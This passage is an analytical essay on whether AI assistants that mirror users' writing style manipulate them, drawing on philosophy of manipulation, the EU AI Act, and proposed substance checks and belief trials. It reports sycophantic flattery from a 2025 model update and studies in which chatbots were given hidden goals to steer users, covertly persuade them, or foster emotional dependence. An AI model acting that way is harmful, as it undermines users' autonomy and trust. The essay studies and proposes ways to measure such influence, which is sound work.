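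Matching could still contribute to a breach. A company might design a financial assistant to talk like each customer so that customers would trust it and not ask about the risks it was hiding. If a customer then lost her savings in an unsuitable investment, that might well meet every condition. The case would rest mainly on the concealment, and a regulator could probably make it without mentioning the assistant's style.

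The April 2025 update reached users after the ban had begun to apply, but the ban would be hard to apply to it. OpenAI didn't set out to manipulate anyone, and users noticed the flattery and complained about it. A company can break the law without intending harm, but the word "purposefully" makes it hard to prosecute an accident of training as a manipulative technique. A separate ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and it might be more relevant to a user with a psychotic illness. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, and a prosecutor, like the psychiatrists, would have difficulty showing that the chatbot was the cause.

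## Which adaptations are benign and which are manipulative

An assistant can treat a user badly without breaking the law or its developer's rules. For example, a user who learned that an assistant had copied her style to win her trust could reasonably object. She would probably say it had manipulated her, though philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

Scholars agree more on how manipulation differs from rational persuasion and coercion than on how to define it. Rational persuasion offers a person reasons to weigh, while coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, imagine a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. She can point out that summer shoppers stay out longer and bring in more commission, or she can threaten to fire anyone who goes home. Either way, the staff know what she is doing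 and can decide how to respond. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, likewise contrasts reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with influence that avoids such scrutiny.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. Suppose someone loves martinis but knows she shouldn't drink. If her friends keep putting martinis in front of her and she gives in, they have tempted her, but she knew what they were doing and made the choice herself. If they instead secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she stays sober as a result, they have manipulated her, even though the articles were accurate and she was better off.

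Users often fail to notice style matching, but that alone doesn't make it a hidden influence in Susser and colleagues' sense, since they don't expect people to know every cause of their choices. A smoker who sees a gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet can guess roughly why it is there, and that is enough. If she learned that alcohol companies had bribed officials to require the photographs so that smokers would drink instead, she would rightly feel manipulated. Similarly, a user who gets a casual reply to a casual question will probably assume that the assistant is being friendly or clear. If the developer had chosen the casual style because tests showed that it made users less likely to check answers, that assumption would be false and the influence would be hidden.

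Their companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), adds that online manipulation targets and exploits people's weaknesses. Style matching always has a target, since it copies one person. It exploits a weakness if it leads that person to believe a claim because it sounds familiar, but not if the familiar words only help them understand it.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, judges an influence by the state of mind it is meant to produce. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. For example, beliefs should be true, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move one of another person's levers away from the setting that he himself thinks is ideal for her. Noggle lists loaded language, code words and tone of voice among the means, but he thinks no means is manipulative in itself. A speaker who describes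 starving children vividly, so that a listener gives their suffering the weight he thinks it deserves, is not manipulating her.

For Noggle, then, the same casual reply could be manipulation from one developer and honest advice from another. A developer manipulates users if it matches their style to make them trust its assistant more than they should, but not if it sincerely overrates the assistant, even if users end up just as credulous. Noggle accepts results of this kind. He holds that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is not a manipulator, though the racist may be doing something worse.

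Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects to the hidden-influence view because people can manipulate each other openly. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She may see what he is doing and still cancel the trip. Susser and colleagues would reply that a person who gives in to a guilt trip they recognise either could not resist it, which makes it coercion, or acted on bad reasons. Klenk also thinks their view puts the burden on the wrong person. If influence stops counting as manipulation whenever the target sees through it, the obvious remedy is to educate users, even though the fault lies with whoever is trying to influence them.

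Klenk proposes that manipulators are careless about reasons. They want someone to do, think or feel something, and they choose a method without regard to whether it reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. The test is whether they would have used the method even if it revealed none. Suppose a developer finds that users understand style-matched replies better and also rate them higher. If the developer would have dropped the feature without the gain in understanding, it cares about reasons. But if the higher ratings alone would have been enough to keep it, the feature is manipulative on Klenk's account, even though users did understand more. By the same test, many ordinary sales techniques and much of what parents do with small children would be manipulative. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong.

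The accounts also differ over failed attempts, which matters because no experiment has shown that matching a user's style changes their beliefs. For Noggle and Klenk, a person acts manipulatively by trying to influence someone in the wrong way. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation happens only if the influence works, so they judge a practice by whether a reasonable person should expect it to manipulate people. If a developer copied users' function words to make them gullible, Noggle would condemn the attempt, while Susser and colleagues might have to conclude that the method doesn't work.

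### When nobody intends the effect

When a model drifts into a partisan's framing, nobody has tried to hide anything or lead anyone astray. The drift is therefore not manipulation under Noggle's account, which requires an intention to lead astray, or under Susser and colleagues' account, which requires an intention to hide.

Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, explain the appeal of such requirements with an example from the philosopher Marcia Baron. It would be strange to apologise for manipulating someone by saying that one hadn't meant to and hadn't realised. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) notes that Baron requires only that a person aim to get their way and be reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne requires even less. She describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who show her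 too little attention. The woman seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, although she isn't conscious of that aim.

Training a model on whatever users reward, without checking what it learns, seems reckless. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) treats manipulation as a matter of what function a means of influence has, so no intention is required. If training preserved a friendly manner because raters liked it, the manner's function is arguably to please people rather than to show them reasons. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes attributing intentions to an AI system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or foreseeable effects. Since April 2025, developers have been able to foresee that training on thumbs-up ratings may produce flattery, so any who do it carelessly now have a weaker excuse than OpenAI had.

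In 2021, Klenk doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons at all, since most couldn't even grasp causes. If he was right, everything an assistant did to influence people would be manipulative, even a clear explanation of a tax rule, and the term would no longer help anyone tell good influence from bad. Judging influence by its function avoids this problem, because an explanation can serve to show a user her reasons whether or not the machine that wrote it understands them.

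### When the belief is true

Suppose a user correctly believes that very few estates owe any estate tax, but mainly because the assistant that told her writes like her friends. If the developer deliberately hid the influence of this style, Susser and colleagues would call it manipulation. Under Noggle's 1996 account, it would not be manipulation if the developer thought the fact was true and relevant and wanted her to give it no more weight than it deserved.

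That seems too lenient, because the user would have accepted a false figure from the same assistant just as readily, so she is no better at judging its next answer. Massimo Renzo's account, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers cases where a manipulator gets someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Noggle himself has since proposed that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, and treating a familiar style as evidence might count as a mistake even when the claim is true.

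Good arguments can also come from someone with bad motives. Jongepier and Klenk describe the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who discovers that voters care about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office, although she doesn't care about it. Jongepier and Klenk think she seems to manipulate the voters, because she uses them purely for her own ends. But she hasn't steered their beliefs, since the arguments persuaded them and they could have checked each one. A model that drifts into a partisan framing does steer people's beliefs, although nobody is trying to manipulate them. The drift is probably the more serious problem for users, because they can't inspect anyone's motives and a bad motive behind a sound argument does them little harm.

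### Five criteria and their exceptions

Calling an influence manipulative doesn't settle whether it is wrong. An interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing a bomb's location has manipulated him, but few people would object. Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics, agreeing on a definition of manipulation is often less important than identifying the feature people complain about and asking whether it is a problem.

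That feature may not be visible in the wording of a reply. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice. For some of them, the chatbot had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or benevolent. The researchers then scored the conversations using existing methods for detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion. Only one of the nine scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14). It therefore helps to consider what an adaptation does and why someone chose it, as well as the text itself. Five criteria help with this, though each has exceptions.

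An adaptation is easiest to defend if the substance stays the same for all users, because people who disagree can then at least start from the same facts. But a pregnant woman and her husband may need different advice about the same painkiller. Identical content can also push everyone the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who always quoted the survival rate would therefore push all her patients toward the operation.

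Adaptation should also serve understanding, but that alone doesn't distinguish benign adaptation from manipulation. Explaining a pension in everyday words helps a user understand it, unlike copying their habit of leaving out commas. But a fraudster may also explain an investment scheme very clearly, because his victims need to understand the returns he promises. Plenty of harmless adaptation, meanwhile, explains nothing. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen counts many small acts that ease awkwardness between people, such as soothing someone's insecurities, as manipulation, and he concludes that manipulation isn't even typically bad. An assistant that joins in with a user's joke is doing something similar to these acts.

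An adaptation is more likely to be benign if the user asked for it, or would accept it if she knew about it and its purpose. Most people would accept an assistant that adjusts its tone to theirs, but some would object if they knew it did so to make them renew their subscriptions. Even informed users can ask for something that misleads them. The owner of a failing business may ask an assistant to be supportive and get nothing but praise. Knowing about an influence also doesn't always protect people from it. Klenk describes a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She hadn't planned to have children and understands exactly how the targeting works, but she begins to have doubts. People may also reject an adaptation that helps them. A user might be mortified to learn that an assistant had simplified its answer because of her spelling,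 even if she needed the simpler answer.

An assistant shouldn't pretend to belong to a group. If it writes "we farmers", it makes a false claim, and writing like a farmer can imply the same thing. But an assistant can use a group's language without claiming to be a member, as when it writes dialogue in Glasgow dialect for a novelist or answers a Welsh speaker in Welsh. A style that isn't associated with any group is also hard to find. Standard English may seem neutral to people who grew up speaking it, but to others it sounds like a doctor or an official, which gives the assistant authority it may not deserve.

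Adaptation is more suspect when it favours a conclusion that someone chose in advance. If a developer has decided that users should support a policy, the assistant can use each user's style, values and moods to win that support. However, an assistant should tell anyone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, and may reasonably use whatever words are most likely to persuade them, because medical evidence settled the matter before they asked. Adaptation can also mislead without a predetermined conclusion, as when a sycophantic assistant misleads both sides of a quarrel by agreeing with each.

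### Five cases

In the table, "yes" means that the adaptation meets the criterion.

| Case | Same substance for all | Serves understanding | User would accept it | Borrows no identity | No conclusion chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language for a medical result | Yes, if the caveats survive | Yes | Nearly always | Yes | Yes |
| A minority dialect used unasked | Yes | Rarely | Often not | No | Usually |
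| A partisan's own terms for a policy | Only if the framing doesn't follow the terms | Slightly | Probably | Doubtful, since it sounds like an ally | Usually |
| A true climate argument recast in the user's values | No | Sometimes | Depends on what she is told | Usually | No |
| A distressed user's tone mirrored back | Often not | Rarely | At the time, perhaps | Doubtful, since it implies shared feeling | Usually |

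Suppose a biopsy report finds no evidence of cancer in the sample but notes some atypical cells, and recommends another biopsy in six months. An assistant might tell the patient, "The sample showed no cancer. Some cells looked unusual, so your doctors want to take another sample in six months." She now knows what matters to her in the report. The simpler "Good news, you don't have cancer" would ignore the chance that the biopsy missed a tumour and leave out her reason to go back. Susser, Noggle and Klenk could all approve of the fuller version. The main danger is that the assistant over-accommodates, deciding from her writing that she can't cope with the details. Giving her the original wording as well would let her judge for herself.

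When an assistant switches into a minority dialect unasked, the user will probably notice at once, but she can't see the reason for it. If the aim is to make her feel that she is talking to one of her own people, Noggle could object that her warmth would depend on a false belief. Klenk could object that a sense of kinship gives her no reason to accept the answer. The attempt may also fail, as it did on average with speakers of African American English. But a user who writes in her own dialect and always gets standard English back may feel that the assistant is correcting her. An assistant can avoid many of these problems by understanding her dialect, never treating it as a mistake, and using it if she asks.

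Repeating a partisan's own term, such as "death tax", is more likely to entrench her view than to change it. If a developer tried to be fair by having the assistant use each side's vocabulary, supporters and opponents would read different descriptions of the same law, and both might take the assistant for an ally. The assistant could instead keep the user's casual tone but write "the estate tax, which opponents call the death tax", giving her the same information with a little less reassurance.

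The climate argument is harder to classify. Suppose an assistant infers that a user values tradition and tells her, truthfully, that closing coal plants would help reduce pollution on the land her grandparents left her. Under the political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for democratic persuasion, persuaders can't appeal to reasons they don't accept. It isn't clear what this would allow a machine to say. If a machine holds no values, the rule would also exclude the usual appeal to children's health. Noggle would permit the argument if the developer sincerely thought that clean land was a relevant consideration. Susser and colleagues would worry that the assistant secretly selected the argument it expected to move her, while she thinks she is reading the case for closing the plants. Klenk would ask whether the assistant's method was aimed at showing her a reason. It gave her a good argument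 only by luck if it would have used a worthless one whenever that seemed more likely to work.

The assistant could address much of this by saying why it chose the argument and mentioning that closing the plants might eliminate jobs or raise electricity bills. The user could then weigh the argument against other considerations and reject it. Since moral reframing has only small and inconsistent effects, a developer would gain little by keeping the selection secret.

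Mirroring a distressed user could do the most harm. If a user writes that she has lost her job and ruined her life, an assistant could echo her by agreeing that everything she worked for is gone. Or it could say that losing a job is awful, and that it is too early to know what it will mean for the rest of her life. Both replies match her seriousness, but only the first accepts her conclusion. Noggle, following Ronald de Sousa, observes that emotions direct attention. Despair draws her attention to reasons for despair, so a reply that deepens it makes other facts harder for her to see. Yet if the model was only continuing in the tone of her message, nobody meant to mislead her, and under accounts that require intention, the reply would not be manipulation.

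The developer's purpose can change whether an adaptation is benign or manipulative. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a user says she feels alone, and a chatbot with a hidden aim of making her dependent offers to be the one place she can come to. The offer may sound as kind as a friend's, but it is meant to keep her coming back. *Manipulation and the AI Act* infers a direct intention from an AI product's description, which mentions an "actual emotional connection" with its users.

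### One voice or many

People who favour adaptive assistants can argue that a single style is never equally good for everyone. An assistant that always writes like a well-educated professional suits users who write that way and makes others do extra work to get the same help. Someone reading in her third language may need shorter sentences, and a frightened patient may need the main point first. They can also argue that adapting shows respect. If an assistant adapts to a lawyer's style but never to a teenager's, the teenager may conclude that it was made for other people.

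Those who prefer that an assistant sound the same to everyone can reply that this makes its honesty easier to check. Two neighbours who disagree about the estate tax could compare their answers and find the same sentences. A journalist could look for bias without imitating many kinds of user. Users' trust would also depend less on the pleasure of hearing someone who sounds like them.

Supporters and critics of style matching could agree on a good deal, since people can get the same facts in different words. OpenAI's rules make roughly this compromise, letting a model adapt its tone to the user more freely than its facts. But substance tends to change with style. Using the same style for everyone also carries a risk, because any slant in it would reach every user.

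On present evidence, a plain default style seems better than copying the user's. Experiments haven't shown that copying a user's style makes a chatbot more trusted, and plain language may account for the gains in understanding. An assistant could write plainly by default and change its register when a user asks or when the question clearly calls for it. For example, a cardiologist who asks about a drug interaction wants a different answer from the one a patient would get. This policy would mainly disadvantage people who find standard English cold or alienating, because they would have to ask for another style.

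### If every wording frames

A defender of adaptation might object that every wording frames its subject, so none is neutral. A surgeon has to describe an operation by how many patients survive or how many die, and if she gives both figures, one has to come first. Some philosophers make a similar point in defence of nudges, which are small changes to how options are presented that influence people's decisions without removing any of the options. They argue that because some framing is often unavoidable, choosing a frame deliberately isn't manipulative.

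The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man travelling to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. He notices a rival for the same job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but this doesn't excuse what he did.

The comparison is imperfect because most passengers bump into each other by accident, while a developer that has tested two wordings and knows which way each one pushes can't choose either innocently. It can still compare how strongly they push. The name "death tax" made only a small difference in the 2002 survey, whereas leaving out the exemption could make a farmer think her family will lose its land. A developer can choose the wording that influences people less, or one that both camps consider fair, and it can choose for reasons other than which way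 the wording pushes. A surgeon who says that 90 of every 100 patients survive and 10 die has still put the survivors first, but her patient has both numbers and can weigh the deaths herself.

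## How to test whether matching steers beliefs

Style matching could change a user's beliefs by changing the content of an answer or by making the same content more convincing, and each possibility needs its own test. A substance check compares the content of replies and needs no participants. A belief trial holds the content fixed and measures people's opinions. With a few additions, the two tests cover most of the criteria for benign adaptation, but no test on users can show why a developer chose a feature.

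### The substance check

The auditor writes one question in several styles, such as formal, casual and a regional dialect, and sends each version to the assistant about 20 times, starting a new conversation each time. All the versions must ask for the same thing, as in "Should Congress repeal the estate tax?" and "should congress just scrap the estate tax or what". A version that says "death tax" belongs in a separate test of vocabulary.

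The auditor then lists the claims in each reply, how confidently the reply states them, and what it recommends. To compare two replies, she divides the number of claims that appear in only one of them by the total number of distinct claims across the two. If there are 10 distinct claims and the replies share seven, 30% differ.

Assistants vary their answers even when the prompt stays the same, so the auditor has to subtract that variation:

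effect of style = difference between styles − difference between reruns of the same prompt

Suppose replies to a formal prompt and a casual one differ in 30% of their claims on average. When each prompt is rerun, its own replies differ from each other in 18% of claims for the formal prompt and 26% for the casual one, an average of 22%. Style then accounts for 8 of the 30 percentage points, and the other 22 would have appeared without any change in style.

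Even 8 points may overstate the effect of style, because any rewording can change an answer, as happened with the paraphrased TruthfulQA questions. If the answers to two casual versions of the estate tax question differed in 27% of claims, style would account for only 3 points of the difference between casual and formal. A careful auditor therefore writes several versions in each style and subtracts the difference within styles from the difference between them.

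The total also doesn't show which claims changed. The answers casual users get might leave out a filing deadline, or they might leave out the $15 million exemption, which matters far more to users' view of the tax. The auditor can choose the most important claims in advance and count how often the answers to each style of question include them. She should also report confidence and recommendations separately, since one reversed recommendation can outweigh several missing details.

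A result for one question could be a fluke. If the effect of style varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, an audit of 200 questions would estimate the average effect to within about 4 points. That would be enough to distinguish an effect of 8 points from zero, but not one of 3 points.

### The belief trial

In the belief trial, each participant talks to a chatbot that either matches their style or keeps to a fixed, plain one. The chatbot argues either for or against a statement such as "Congress should repeal the estate tax". Random assignment of style and side produces four groups, or arms. Afterwards, participants rate their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100. Asking how persuasive the chatbot seemed would not be a reliable substitute, because the chatbot that seems more persuasive can be the one that changes beliefs less.

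steering from matching = [(matched for − matched against) − (fixed for − fixed against)] / 2

Suppose the average final opinions are:

| Chatbot's style | Argued for | Argued against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| Fixed | 57 | 47 | 10 |

The gap was 2 points wider with the matched chatbot than with the fixed one. Each gap combines a push towards the statement and a push away from it, so matching added an average of 1 point to each push.

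Comparing a "for" arm with an "against" arm removes several other influences on people's answers. Answers may drift after any discussion of a subject, and people who begin with extreme answers tend to give milder ones later. A friendly chatbot might also make people more likely to agree with any statement. These effects should raise or lower answers in both arms by similar amounts, so they cancel out.

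The trial has to be large because opinions vary far more than matching is likely to move them:

people per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × standard deviation² / effect²

The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided 5% significance test, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size if it exists. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the trial needs about 4,900 people per arm to detect an effect of 1 point, and about 1,225 to detect 2 points. That standard deviation is realistic because belief changes varied by that much among participants who received no warnings in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*.

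Four arms of 4,900 people require 19,600 participants in total, which is expensive but possible. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) had 19,145 participants across two experiments on political persuasion. Smaller effects soon become impractical to detect. Personalisation added 0.43 points in the large British trials, and detecting an effect that small would take about 26,500 people per arm.

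Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by asking for people's opinions beforehand. If earlier answers explain half the variation in final ones, the trial needs half as many people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, adjusted for six earlier measures of each participant's opinion, among other things. By a rough calculation, this made their main estimate about twice as precise, which would otherwise have required four times as many participants. But participants who are asked the same question repeatedly may work out what the study is about.

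A large enough trial is informative even if it finds no effect. With 4,900 people per arm, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so a result of zero would rule out an average effect of 1 point. Matching could still persuade some people and repel others, as slang might. To detect this, researchers would have to name such groups in advance and recruit enough people from each.

### Keeping the arguments the same

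The belief trial isolates style only if the matched and fixed chatbots make the same arguments. The simplest way to ensure this is to write the arguments first. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), put six short arguments for each side of a policy on cards. For example, one card against high-speed rail warned that such projects tend to run over budget. The study used the cards for a comparison group that didn't talk to a chatbot, but a belief trial could use similar cards as the chatbot's script.

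A language model would reword each card in the participant's style, with instructions not to add, drop, strengthen or soften any claim. It should also reword the cards for the fixed style. Editing by ChatGPT made complaints to financial firms more persuasive regardless of who read them, so if the model reworded only the matched cards, the effect of better writing could be mistaken for the effect of matching. Checkers who don't know the purpose of the trial can then run the substance check on both sets of cards.

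A scripted chatbot may seem stilted because it can't answer objections freely. Giving both chatbots the same instructions and letting them talk is more natural, but it doesn't keep their arguments equal. Velez and colleagues told one version of an assistant to argue for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and another to argue against it. Both instructions used the same template, differing only in the words for the assistant's position. Participants still averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned the policy with the supportive version, compared with 1.8 with the opposing one. The opposing version also tended to concede the policy's benefits before criticising it.

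A compromise is to have one model choose the next card and another reword it. The first model would receive only a plain summary of the participant's objection, so the participant's style couldn't influence the choice. Participants might still raise different objections to a chatbot that sounds like them, so the researchers would have to report any differences in which cards people saw.

If most participants write casually, the matched chatbot will be casual and the fixed-style one won't, so any difference between them might arise because casual language is more persuasive to everyone. Researchers can separate the two explanations by adding a pair of arms in which the chatbot copies the style of another, randomly chosen participant. Casual replies would then be just as common as in the matched arms. If copying another participant's style changed beliefs just as much, matching the user's own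 style would not explain the difference.

### Comprehension and confidence

A matched reply may change someone's mind because she finally understands the argument, so an extra point of persuasion isn't necessarily steering. Researchers therefore need to measure comprehension as well as belief, using questions about the cards, such as what share of deaths leads to any estate tax. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot's replies were easy to understand, and the average ratings ranged from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. Ratings that high leave little room for improvement, and people can find a text easy without understanding it.

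If matching changes opinions but not comprehension scores, better understanding probably doesn't explain the change. If comprehension scores rise too, the result is harder to interpret, because people who understood more may differ in other ways from those who understood less. Researchers could also compare strong and weak arguments, since better understanding should help weak arguments less than strong ones. They would need to tell participants afterwards which arguments were weak and why.

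The trial should also ask how sure people are, because confidence and opinion can change separately, and an agreement scale could miss much of the change in confidence. In the DISARM experiment, confidence rose by about 11 points out of 100 whether or not people received warnings, although the warnings greatly reduced the change in their beliefs. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, and there was no evidence that they strengthened those views.

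### Counting manipulative cues

Searching transcripts for manipulation would be much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people. Akbulut and colleagues did both, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which was told to win them over using manipulative cues. For others, the model had the same hidden goal but was not told to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone. The rest read cards instead. An AI judge then searched the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency.

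The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the model had been told to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. The extra cues made little difference to opinion. Among people who began on the other side of a policy question, about 49% switched sides when the model had been told to use cues and 46% when it had only the hidden goal, which was not a significant difference. About 31% switched after reading the cards.

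Individual cues correlated with belief change in different directions. People who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while those who encountered attacks on an out-group, or attempts to make them doubt the people and institutions around them, were more likely to. These correlations don't establish causation. A model might appeal to guilt because a participant was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it was slightly persuasive.

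Style matching isn't among the eight cues, so a chatbot could copy a user's style perfectly and show none of them. Adding it to the list would only show how often matching occurs. The study does show that a trial should cover the subjects and populations of interest. Compared with the cards, the chatbot was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, and results from India usually differed from those in the other two countries. A trial of matching on tax policy with American participants may therefore be a poor guide to its effects on health advice in India.

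### What disclosure can reveal

Disclosing an influence and seeing how people react seems a natural way to find out whether it depends on being hidden. In the DISARM experiment, published in October 2026, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice, and the chatbot secretly steered them towards something harmful. Someone who asked about managing money, for instance, might be nudged towards risky investments. For about half the participants, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. Labels then marked manipulative replies, and these participants could open a label to see which phrase used a tactic and what hidden aim it might serve.

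Participants who didn't see the disclosures moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim, while those who did moved 3.3 points. Disclosure prevented most of the effect, even though the first three replies came without a warning.

The 12-point difference doesn't prove that the chatbot's influence depended on secrecy. A warning that a chatbot is manipulative gives people a reason to distrust everything it says, including good advice. Participants who saw the disclosures rated the chatbot as less ethical, less reliable and less capable. Both groups talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much the same warnings would have reduced an honest chatbot's influence.

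A trial of matching could measure that general distrust by adding disclosure to both styles. Some people in the matched arms would read that the assistant copies their wording, and some in the fixed arms would read that it uses the same style for everyone. If disclosure reduced persuasion only in the matched arms, that would suggest the effect of matching depended partly on people not knowing about it. The trial could also vary whether the notice gives a reason for the copying, since users may object to the reason more than to the copying itself.

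The content of a disclosure makes a large difference. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. Labels attributing a message to an AI or to a human expert did not change how persuasive it was, although most participants believed the labels. Knowing who wrote an argument gives a reader less to act on than knowing that a particular phrase is meant to frighten her.

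An influence that survives disclosure may still be harmful, since a user may keep trusting a familiar voice after learning why it sounds familiar. Researchers also can't rely on users to object. The DISARM team classified 1,927 messages from participants who had the disclosures and found that 40.5% showed no resistance and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives.

Disclosure also requires someone to know about the influence. The DISARM labels came from the chatbot's plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier agreed with human annotators barely more often than chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other. If a model learned to match users during training, there may be no such plan to reveal. An auditor could still measure the matching and tell users that it happens, but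 she couldn't tell them its purpose.

### Weeks instead of minutes

Experiments that last a few minutes are a poor guide to how an assistant affects someone who uses it every day. Velez and colleagues built their own assistant, with web search and other features of commercial products, and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the assistant began arguing against some participants' views on a universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally in conversation.

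Eight weeks of this covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). Another group used an unmodified assistant throughout, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot, which moved support by 21 points. A more sensitive three-question scale did detect a covert effect, about a tenth the size of the open one.

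One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and only briefly. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the participants who were meant to receive the covert arguments never did. But this doesn't explain everything, because people whose earlier conversations offered more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as people whose earlier conversations offered few, and their opinions changed no more.

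In this test of covert argument, the researchers did not vary style. An assistant can match a user's style in every reply, including replies about recipes and spreadsheets, but it can push her towards a view of basic income only in replies that deal with the subject. This limits its influence in ordinary use. The greater worry is that months of matching might build trust that would make a later argument more persuasive.

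A longer trial could test this directly. For eight weeks, participants would use an assistant that either matches their style or keeps a fixed one, and it would not try to persuade them of anything. The same assistant would then openly argue for or against a policy, using the prepared cards, and the researchers would apply the formula to the final opinions. They would also have to track who drops out. In the basic income study, about 81% of each group answered the final survey, but people who dislike being copied might leave a trial of matching early. Their absence would make matching look more effective than it is.

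A test should measure opinions again some weeks later. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift lasted. An earlier part of their study gives some evidence. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which praised social media to some people and gave others a balanced account. Three weeks later, about 60% of the difference in opinion between the two groups remained.

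### AI judges and simulated users

AI judges make the substance check practical, since people could hardly read thousands of replies line by line. Random mistakes by the judge do limited harm because they add to both the differences between styles and the differences between reruns, so subtracting the second from the first removes much of the error. Mistakes that depend on style are more serious. If a judge misses hedges written in slang, the results will show casual users getting more confident answers even if they aren't. Auditors can test for this bias by deleting hedges from some formal and some casual replies and counting how many deletions the judge detects in each style.

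Judging manipulation is harder than listing claims. The AI judge that Akbulut and colleagues used was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human labels only 57.3% of the time on difficult ones. The human labels weren't very reliable either. On a small sample of the difficult cases, experts agreed slightly more with the AI judge than with ordinary people, but neither agreement rate was much better than chance.

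AI models can predict changes in belief to some extent, but not accurately enough to replace a trial. Shen and colleagues gave four models the transcripts of real conversations, along with each person's initial belief, and asked them to predict the final one. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, and the average error was about 14 to 17 points out of 100. Some models also overestimated the average change by 2 points or more, which is larger than the effect a trial of matching might need to detect. A bias that was the same in both arms would cancel out when they were compared, but a model that overestimated the effect of friendly prose would distort the comparison by overrating one arm more than the other.

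Using simulated users also makes the results less certain. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the human participants with a language model, Gemini 3 Pro's rate of manipulative responses rose from 30.3% to 64.5% with explicit instructions, and from 8.8% to 22.3% with only a hidden goal. The researchers think the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones and so drew different replies.

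Simulated users may also be too easily manipulated, or at least too predictable. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played a user seeking advice from 13 other models, and a version of GPT-4o then rated how manipulative each adviser had been and how well the user had resisted. The two ratings had a correlation of −0.89, so advisers rated as more manipulative generally met less resistance. The correlation is this strong partly because each data point averaged 200 conversations. But the same model also produced both ratings, and it may have rated resistance lower simply because the adviser was manipulative. With real people, Akbulut and colleagues found that some manipulative cues were associated with less persuasion.

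Researchers can still use simulated users to rehearse a trial, so they can catch a chatbot running out of arguments or getting a dialect wrong before they pay 19,600 people to talk to it. But they can't learn from a simulation how someone who grew up speaking that dialect would feel about hearing it from a machine.
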